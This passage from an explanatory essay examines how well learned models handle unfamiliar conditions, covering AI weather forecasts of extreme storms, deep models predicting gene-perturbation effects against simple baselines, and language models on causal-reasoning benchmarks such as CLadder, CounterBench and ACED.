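*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of general-purpose models, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference values. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did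 worse on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction.

### Forecasts in a warmer or colder climate

A change in climate affects all weather, not only the extremes. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024), Rackow and colleagues used three learned models, without retraining them, to make ten-day forecasts from pre-industrial, present-day and future conditions. The future climate was 2.9°C warmer than the pre-industrial one. They report that the models worked well in all three climates, with some limitations.

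A ten-day forecast starts from a state that already contains the warmer air, so the model only has to predict how that state will change. Small errors in the average temperature can still matter. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that learned weather and climate models predict temperatures that are too low for today's climate. Their predictions are biased towards the climate in the middle of their training period, 25 to 30 years before the dates being forecast. The climate model ACE2 takes the carbon dioxide level as an input, but this didn't fully remove the bias.

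According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), learned models that add local detail to climate projections can underestimate future change if they are trained only on past climate data, and do better when their training includes simulations of warmer climates.

### Evidence that learned models contain some physics

Good forecasts of unfamiliar disturbances suggest that these models do more than match patterns. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), Hakim and Masanam ran four standard experiments on Pangu-Weather. They added an artificial local disturbance, unlike anything in the training data, and checked whether it developed and spread as atmospheric theory predicts. They conclude that the model "encodes realistic physics" for these cases.

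In the real atmosphere, tiny random differences between two starting states grow until they lead to different weather, which is known as the butterfly effect. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances from the first step, and cites earlier work that found no butterfly effect in the model.

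These findings are compatible with FourCastNet's failure on unseen storms. A network can learn how disturbances of ordinary strength behave and apply this to new places and shapes, yet learn nothing reliable about much stronger disturbances. Similarly, the orbit transformer could continue new ellipses without having learned Newton's law. The four experiments didn't involve extreme disturbances, so they don't show whether Pangu-Weather would predict them better than FourCastNet.

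### Do hybrid models extrapolate better?

A hybrid model keeps some of the physical equations and learns the rest. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity with a Hybrid AI-Physics Climate Model* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, NeuralGCM. Its conventional core calculates the atmosphere's large-scale motion, and neural networks replace the parameterisations. Because the whole program is differentiable, developers can train the networks on the errors of the complete forecast.

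The developers of NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, built in physics partly so that it would perform better on unfamiliar data, such as data from a changed climate. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) includes a test on warmer years, but those years probably differ from the training data much less than a Category 5 storm differs from a Category 2 storm. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that an advantage for hybrids on unseen storms "should not be assumed" until someone had demonstrated it. The size of any advantage is therefore unknown, and it can't be estimated from the success of HRES on record-breaking weather, because HRES has no learned parameterisations.

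Tropical cyclones strengthen through condensation in clouds too small for NeuralGCM's grid, so its neural networks have to represent much of the process. The equations of motion would still hold in an unprecedented storm, but the networks would face conditions outside their training data, which is a reason to doubt the model's forecasts of such storms. Repeating on NeuralGCM the experiment that left cyclones out of the training data would show how much the equations compensate for that gap.

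Physics can also help by supplying training data. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record, then training learned models on the results. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show another way to create such storms. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A learned model could train on such storms without containing any physical equations, but the accuracy of its forecasts would depend on whether the simulated storms were realistic.

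## Predicting the effects of gene changes that were never tested

Biologists can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose by making one gene in a living cell more or less active, then measuring how the activity of the other genes changes. Such an experiment, known as a perturbation, is an intervention in the causal sense. Comparing a model's predictions with the measured changes therefore tests directly whether the model can predict what an intervention will do.

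A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of that RNA, called the gene's expression, shows how active the gene is. CRISPR activation raises a gene's activity, and CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lowers it. Perturb-seq, the usual experiment, makes many such changes in a population of cells and counts the RNA in each cell separately. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million pairs. The same change can also have different effects in different cell types, so laboratories can test only a small fraction of the combinations.

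Many researchers hoped that single-cell foundation models would predict the effects of untested gene changes. These models are large neural networks pretrained on RNA counts from millions of cells, most of which had not been experimentally altered. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so a network that had learned these patterns might also predict what happens when one of the genes changes. According to a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, researchers simulate switching off a gene by setting its expression to zero in the network's input, then read the predicted expression of the other genes.

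### Adding two effects together

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA) with very simple predictors. They added a linear output layer to scBERT, Geneformer and UCE because these models weren't designed for this task.

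The first test used K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, in which earlier researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. One baseline always predicted no change from undisturbed cells. The other, the additive baseline, predicted

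expression with A activated + expression with B activated − expression in undisturbed cells.

Suppose a third gene has an expression of 5 in undisturbed cells, on a logarithmic scale where each unit is a doubling. Activating gene A raises it to 6, and activating gene B raises it to 7. The additive baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 when both are activated. If the measured value differs from 8 by more than noise would explain, A and B interact.

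| Measured with both genes activated | Kind of interaction | Error of additive baseline | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | Buffering (weaker than the sum) | 1 | 2 |
| 9.5 | Synergistic (stronger than the sum) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Opposite (the direction reverses) | 4 | 1 |

The researchers scored each prediction by squaring the error for each of the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, adding the squares and taking the square root. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same when the researchers chose other sets of genes or measured correlation instead of this distance.

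The additive baseline can't predict interactions, so a deep model with a larger total error could still be useful for finding them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair of changed genes and a measured gene. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed enough from the sum of the single effects. None of the models found interactions better than the "no change" baseline.

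That baseline does better than one might expect because it differs most from the sum where the single effects are large. In the example, it predicts 5, which is 3 below the sum and so counts as a predicted interaction. Buffering was also about four times as common as synergy in the data. The baseline can never predict synergy, but the deep models rarely predicted it either, and were even more rarely right when they did. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had activated.

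### Genes that no training experiment had changed

In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of lowering the activity of a gene that no experiment in their training data had changed. The data came from K562 cells and another human cell line, RPE1. Here the simplest baseline was the average expression over all the training perturbations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also fitted a linear model,

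expression ≈ G · W · Pᵀ + b,

where G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P describes each perturbation with ten numbers, W contains the fitted weights and b is the average. None of the deep models they could test on this task consistently beat the average or the linear model.

G and P can come from other data, so the linear model could also be used to measure how much different kinds of pretraining helped. With gene descriptions learned by scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average but didn't consistently beat the version fitted to the training data alone. With perturbation descriptions taken from experiments on the other cell line, it consistently beat every other model.

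### What undisturbed cells can't show

The preprint of the study, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects do not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, suggested that the deep models did badly partly because their pretraining data were observational. If genes A and B tend to be active together in undisturbed cells, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third gene may drive both, and the same data can fit all three explanations. A network given zero for A will probably predict a low value for B, because B is usually quiet when A is, but that prediction will be right only if A drives B.

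The success of pretraining on perturbations fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the linear model had learned a causal graph. The model's descriptions summarised what the perturbations had done in another cell line, so they already contained part of the answer. Its predictions were also more accurate for genes that were more similar in the two lines. This resembles how FourCastNet forecast strong Pacific storms after training on strong storms in other oceans.

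The causal explanation also works less well for the pairs. All the models that trained on the pairs data were given interventional data showing the effect of activating each gene on its own, but they combined these effects badly. Adding the two effects would have given more accurate predictions.

### Noise and too few experiments

Measurement noise is another possible reason for the poor results. In November 2026, Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds models of cell signalling, announced a study of more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level. The company reports that better measurements predictably improve a model's performance and that many current technologies capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules. Noise may therefore limit what a network can learn from undisturbed cells. But noise in the test measurements can't explain why one linear model did better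 with perturbation data than with gene descriptions from scGPT, because both versions were evaluated on the same test.

The explanation that the deep models had too few perturbations to learn from is harder to separate from the causal one. They had only 162 in the first test, which is very few for a large network. More experiments would help under either explanation. The two differ on whether more undisturbed cells would help, and pretraining on millions of those had brought little benefit. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four data sets, which they describe as all coming from cancer cell lines, and that some of the perturbations may not have worked as intended.

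### The dispute over error measures

Critics also argue that the usual error measures favour predicting the average. Many perturbations cause similar changes, such as a general stress response, and the average captures these. Suppose every perturbation raises a gene's expression by 3 units, and a specific effect adds 1 unit in half of the experiments and subtracts 1 in the other half. The true changes are 4 and 2. Always predicting 3 gives an error of 1. A model that predicts 5.2 and 0.8 gets the direction of the specific effect right but exaggerates its size, so its error is 1.2. It scores worse, though it would be far more useful for choosing which gene to target.

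*Systema*, which presents a framework for separating specific effects from such shared changes, reports that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten data sets. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) warns that scores across all genes can overstate accuracy on specific effects, because genes that vary little between perturbations dominate those scores. *PerturBench* (2024) objects that several critical studies, including that of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, used only mean squared error.

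The published version of that study partly addresses this objection by also reporting the correlation between predicted and measured changes, which doesn't penalise a model for exaggerating every change by the same factor. The deep models still didn't perform best. However, this correlation uses changes relative to undisturbed cells, so a prediction of the average still gets credit for capturing the shared response.

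Some researchers have since replied that the measures are badly calibrated (summarised in Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't*, 2026). The review of single-cell methods cites several newer benchmarks on whose measures foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". These newer measures have practical value, because a model that ranks affected genes well but gets the sizes of the changes wrong could still help a biologist choose experiments. But good scores on them support a narrower claim than the one scGPT's and scFoundation's developers made, that their models could predict the changes in expression.

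In slides for an industry workshop, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out that noise can dominate a score that covers all genes. They add that a score for only the most strongly affected genes leaves out genes that should stay the same, so a model could predict changes everywhere without a penalty. They suggest that researchers also predict outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

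### Two rounds of the Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual competition that tests predictions against hidden experiments. Its scientists used CRISPRi to lower the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. Entrants could train on 150 of these perturbations, while 50 were kept for a public test and 100 for the final test (*PRiMeFlow*, 2026).

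The organisers used three measures: whether each prediction resembled the right perturbation more than the others, whether the model identified the genes that changed, and the average error over all genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on the third measure. The rules didn't penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. Entrants also found that they could improve their score on the first measure by making all their predicted changes larger.

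The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a new foundation model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Its members said purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines. The third-place team used a statistical method to combine perturbation measurements from several other cell lines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a simple model from 1970 came 15th and was among the best on a broader set of seven measures. Altos Labs won the prize for that broader set with a neural network pretrained on about 7 million cells, including some from its own perturbation experiments.

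The 2026 competition was harder because it provided no training set. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants received only profiles of undisturbed cells from each new cell line and a list of genes to knock down, though they could use any other data they had. According to DeepTech深科技's Chinese report on the results, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), public experiments already covered 277 of the 300 test genes in K562 cells and 298 in two other lines. Most of the knockdowns had therefore been tested in other cells, although nobody outside Arc had seen their effects in the test cells.

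| Place and team | Score | Main data and method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Illumina | 0.4399 | Own perturbation atlas, weighted by statistical methods |
| 2. FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public perturbation data sets, no pretrained foundation model |
| 3. Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | Foundation model combined with measured CRISPRi effects |

The top five teams all started from effects measured in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, credits its win to its algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers perturbations in more than 200 cell lines. Its large lead suggests that broad interventional data helped, though the teams' methods also differed. FlowState, a team of two, came second using public data from 128 studies, so a team could place high without access to private experiments. Xaira had trained its foundation model on more than 37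 million cells but didn't rely on that model's predictions alone.

The results also show that the models are far from predicting effects specific to a cell type. According to DeepTech深科技, Arc found that the ten leading models on the validation cells predicted responses to the same knockdown that were too alike across cell lines, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the experiments. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models still added little to a direct measurement from another cell line. Illumina's model also predicted about 500 significantly changed genes for a typical knockdown, while the experiments usually found between 22 and 44. It still won by a wide margin, which suggests that even six measures together didn't penalise this error heavily.

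Scores fell on the brain tumour line U-87MG, where a typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines. Borrowed measurements seem to work least well where the response is unusual.

### CellGemma and the use of gene networks

The clearest recent gain for a deep model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs and immune signals. The model, CellGemma, predicts how a response differs from the average response, so it can't score well just by reproducing what the responses share. Over 32 tests, it recovered 49 per cent of the signal achievable given the quality of the experiments, compared with 33 per cent for the average response.

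The next table gives correlations between predicted and measured changes for five of the gene tests. GEARS and TxPert, unlike scGPT, use networks of known relationships between genes.

| Test | scGPT | GEARS | TxPert | Average | CellGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gene, K562 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| New gene, RPE1 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| New gene, 2025 Challenge cells | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
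| Pair, both genes seen singly | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Pair, neither gene seen | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The developers ran these tests themselves, and this comparison leaves out the additive baseline, which models need to beat on pairs. Still, CellGemma beat the average on new genes, which is evidence that a deep model can now do better than the simplest predictor. It used far more perturbation data than the models of 2025, but it also used a larger pretraining set, a different prediction target and descriptions of local protein networks. We can't tell from the overall score how much each of these contributed. The researchers also used CellGemma to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. In laboratory tests, some compounds absent from its training data had this effect, though the results varied between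 cell lines.

Using a gene network has not been enough on its own. GEARS and TxPert did worse than the average in all eight of the gene tests. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS did better than a more explicit method, which infers which genes regulate which and spreads the effect of a perturbation along that network. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues later found that GEARS didn't reliably beat the average. *GPerturb*, a statistical model that doesn't use prior knowledge of how genes are related, had about the same correlation as GEARS on pairs of genes. Turbine warned in 2026 that building "well-known biology" into a model "may backfire spectacularly".

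These results count against today's gene networks, which are a poor substitute for a causal graph. GEARS uses annotations that group genes by the processes they take part in, but these don't show which gene influences another, or whether it raises or lowers the other's activity. The results don't test a correct causal model of the cell, and Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent would need something close to one to adapt to every possible intervention. Building such a model would take many more perturbation experiments. Tahoe Therapeutics, the Arc Institute and the research organisation Biohub are now producing a data set with more than 120 million cells exposed to drugs. Arc's director, Silvana Konermann, says that varied, high-quality perturbation data are "still scarce and needed".

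## Language models and causal questions

Single-cell foundation models were trained mostly on undisturbed cells, which may be one reason they predicted the effects of gene changes badly. A similar question arises for language models, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote, without acting on the world it describes. If observation alone can't reveal causes, a model trained only to predict text might lack causal structure however accurate it becomes.

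### Seeing, intervening and imagining

Judea Pearl argued for this view in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, includes how likely patients who take a drug are to recover, written P(y | x). The second, intervening, includes how likely patients are to recover if we give them the drug, written P(y | do(x)). The third, imagining, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who recovered after taking the drug would have recovered without it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes such questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are what actually happened and y_x is the outcome if X had been x.

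Answers at a higher level determine those at lower levels, but not the reverse. The two Gaussian models, X → Y and Y → X, give the same answers to every question about seeing but different answers about do(X = 3). Similarly, answers at the second level don't determine those at the third. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. These results would occur if the drug did nothing, but also if it cured everyone who would have died and killed everyone who would have recovered. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but died without it in the second.

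In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

Pearl argued that a machine learning system that optimises any property of its observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the first level of his causal hierarchy. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute this claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

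### Text that reports experiments

Text contains interventional data as well as observational data. A medical article might report that 50 of 500 patients randomly assigned a drug died, compared with 100 of 500 assigned a placebo. A network that learns to predict such sentences learns something about P(death | do(drug)). Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional when someone reads about them in a paper instead of running the experiment.

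I think the theorem still applies here, but to the writing of the article rather than to the drug. The network has only observational data on how articles come about, so it may not be able to predict how they would change under a different editor. Its data on the drug, however, include the results of an intervention.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal facts but argue that language models merely recite them. They call the language models of the time "weak 'causal parrots'" and conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly when its training text contained the relevant facts, because correlations between words are then enough.

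This shifts the dispute to systems that no text describes. A model can't repeat causes it has read about, so it has to calculate them from information in the question or discover them by experiment. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to experiment only from records of another agent's experiments. They built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every round. An expert program changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the intervention that would most increase a given target variable. The network, a transformer, learned to predict the expert's actions and never acted during training.

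In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to increase E. The network now ran its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices agreed with the expert's significantly more often than with those of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The network learned to experiment once on each of those five and not on the others, including when the five had never appeared together in training.

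This is consistent with the theorem, because the network learned a procedure from the records and then used its own experiments to get the missing data about the new system. In a follow-up, observing the new system without experimenting on it was not enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and in the test the answer was the third. Chinchilla needed a good deal of help. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning, and the researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties.

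These experiments show that passive training doesn't rule out learning how to investigate causes, but they don't measure how often ordinary text teaches it. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert always ran the right experiments, whereas published research includes many badly designed ones.

### Recalling causes

Language models are still useful when they only repeat known causes. If a model was trained on text saying that smoking causes lung cancer, its answers can inform someone who is planning a study, and some researchers use such answers as a starting point for causal analysis. But *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models' scores dropped sharply on causal questions that postdated their training data. That research tested older models, and the newer questions may also have been harder.

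### Reasoning from a description

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause, a test meant to prevent models from answering from memory. Each item lists which variables are correlated or independent, followed by a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim must be true.

For example, consider the claim that A directly causes C, where A, B and C form a closed system with no hidden causes. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. If C caused both A and B, or lay on a chain between them, A and B would normally be correlated. Both arrows must therefore point to C, so the claim is valid. Now suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. The claim is invalid because it is true in only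 one of them.

The early scores were poor. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), which lists them alongside its own results, reports an F1 of 29 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 20 for random guessing. F1 is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. Because about 85 per cent of the claims are invalid, rejecting them all would have been more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 65 per cent.

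Fine-tuned models scored well on the original test sentences but much worse when the researchers changed the wording. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when they paraphrased the sentences, and GPT-3's fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed the variables. Neither change affects the logic, so the models must have relied heavily on the wording of the training items.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did much better without fine-tuning. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested two of them in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when one prompt described the PC algorithm and 84 when they split it into four prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and 80. Both models were nearly perfect at the first two steps and made most of their errors later. The prompts supplied the method, so these scores measure how well a model carries out a causal procedure, not whether it would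 choose that procedure unprompted.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues had used similar prompts on five earlier models in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024). They found that the gains persisted after renaming and paraphrasing, though most of those models still scored below 50.

### Does a high score require the graph?

A second test from Jin's group, CLadder, describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Here is one in the same style, with invented numbers. Half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Among these, 40 per cent recover with a drug and 30 per cent without it. Among the mildly ill, 90 per cent recover with it and 80 per cent without. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones.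 Does the drug make recovery more likely?

Overall, 45 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 75 per cent of untreated ones, but we need the causal graph to calculate the drug's effect correctly. If severity influences who gets the drug, we have to weight severe and mild cases equally, because they are equally common in the hospital. The drug then raises recovery from 55 to 65 per cent. If the drug instead influences severity, it lowers recovery from 75 to 45 per cent.

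The first language models tested on CLadder scored slightly above chance. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested recent models on them. They also used *CounterBench* (2025), a separate test of counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names. Guessing scores 50 per cent on both tests.

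| Predictor | CLadder (%) | CounterBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 81.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 52.1 |
| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8 | 79.1 |

The random forest used only surface features, such as the length of the question, certain phrases and the first few probabilities. In CLadder's questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions, the graph or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, changing "hard-working" to "working" made GPT-5.2 go from always right to almost always wrong.

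Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the test in their training data. Four open models that had probably not been trained on the test scored between 52 and 64 per cent, then above 80 per cent after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

This is strong evidence against using CLadder as proof of causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason causally. If the answer rarely depends on the graph, deleting the graph shows little about how a model would handle questions where the graph matters. Extra reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, which is easier to explain if the model was calculating something. GPT-5.5 scored about 94 per cent on questions with invented words and 95 per cent on stories that contradict common sense, so recall of real-world facts doesn't explain its performance.

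Scores on CounterBench did not improve between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the newer models are far better at most other reasoning tasks. This could reflect a real gap in counterfactual reasoning, but ambiguous questions or a fault in the one-word answer format could also explain it, and the paper reports no check for either.

Open-ended questions are also hard for language models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to trace the long-term consequences of imaginary changes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 65, well below the maximum. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms tend to be more stable.

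### Choosing experiments

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new causal model for every test, so an agent cannot rely on recall. The agent studies past measurements of imaginary crystals and adjusts the properties of one crystal to see what changes. It then predicts the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same equations, and states the causal graph.

In systems of six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time from observations alone, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent and its graphs' F1 rose to 0.80. An agent can predict well with a poor graph because the second crystal's other properties are all visible, so it needs only the equation for frequency and can ignore how the other properties affect one another. The arrows missing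 from its graph would matter if it had to predict what else would change when someone heated the second crystal.

The agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused. In failed runs, their final equations often did not fit measurements they had already made. Asking the smaller GPT-5-mini to check its equations against its data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48 to 60 per cent.

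*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. The output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or hospital ward, has dropped, and an agent has 15 experiments to find a repair using about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assign their causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses can mislead. A repair must achieve at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement. For full acceptance, the agent must also give a largely correct explanation of the cause.

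GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53 per cent of the systems and gained full acceptance in 43 per cent. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51 per cent, though it rarely identified the mechanism. The program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look up earlier data. When Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose to 56 per cent, from 41 per cent in its first run.

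No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes. Repairs that had to differ between two subgroups were just as hard. The GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the right direction about 90 per cent of the time, but they tried a working repair in only about half of their investigations. In the other half, they usually missed a second control or the right dose. Chen and colleagues say further experiments would be needed to tell whether such failures come from causal reasoning, statistics or the search itself.

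### Does causal skill carry over?

A second part of ACED gives the agent the causal question or decision, but the agent still has to collect the evidence. The table compares each model's best score on this part across three agent designs with its acceptance rate for repairs.

| Model | Stated questions and decisions (%) | Repairs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | Under 4 |
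| GPT-6 Astra | 77 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77 | 32 |

The models that did best on stated questions did worse at repairs. The agents had only four turns for each stated question, so the GPT-6 models may have lost points by using those turns poorly. Even so, someone choosing a model to investigate a failing system would have chosen badly by relying on the first column.

Training language models on one set of causal questions slightly improves their answers on another. After fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four open models in Clarke's study scored between 59 and 72 per cent on CounterBench, up from about 50. But the random forest scored higher using surface features, so the gain needn't come from causal reasoning.

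None of these studies measured whether models with higher causal scores lose less accuracy under distribution shift on ordinary tasks, such as reading X-rays from a new hospital. A fair comparison would have to control for general ability, since stronger models may do better at both. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent with the true causal model of a hospital could adapt to any known change there, but it doesn't show whether skill at causal puzzles helps. An agent with that skill would still have to learn the hospital's causal model, and few hospitals could let it run the experiments.
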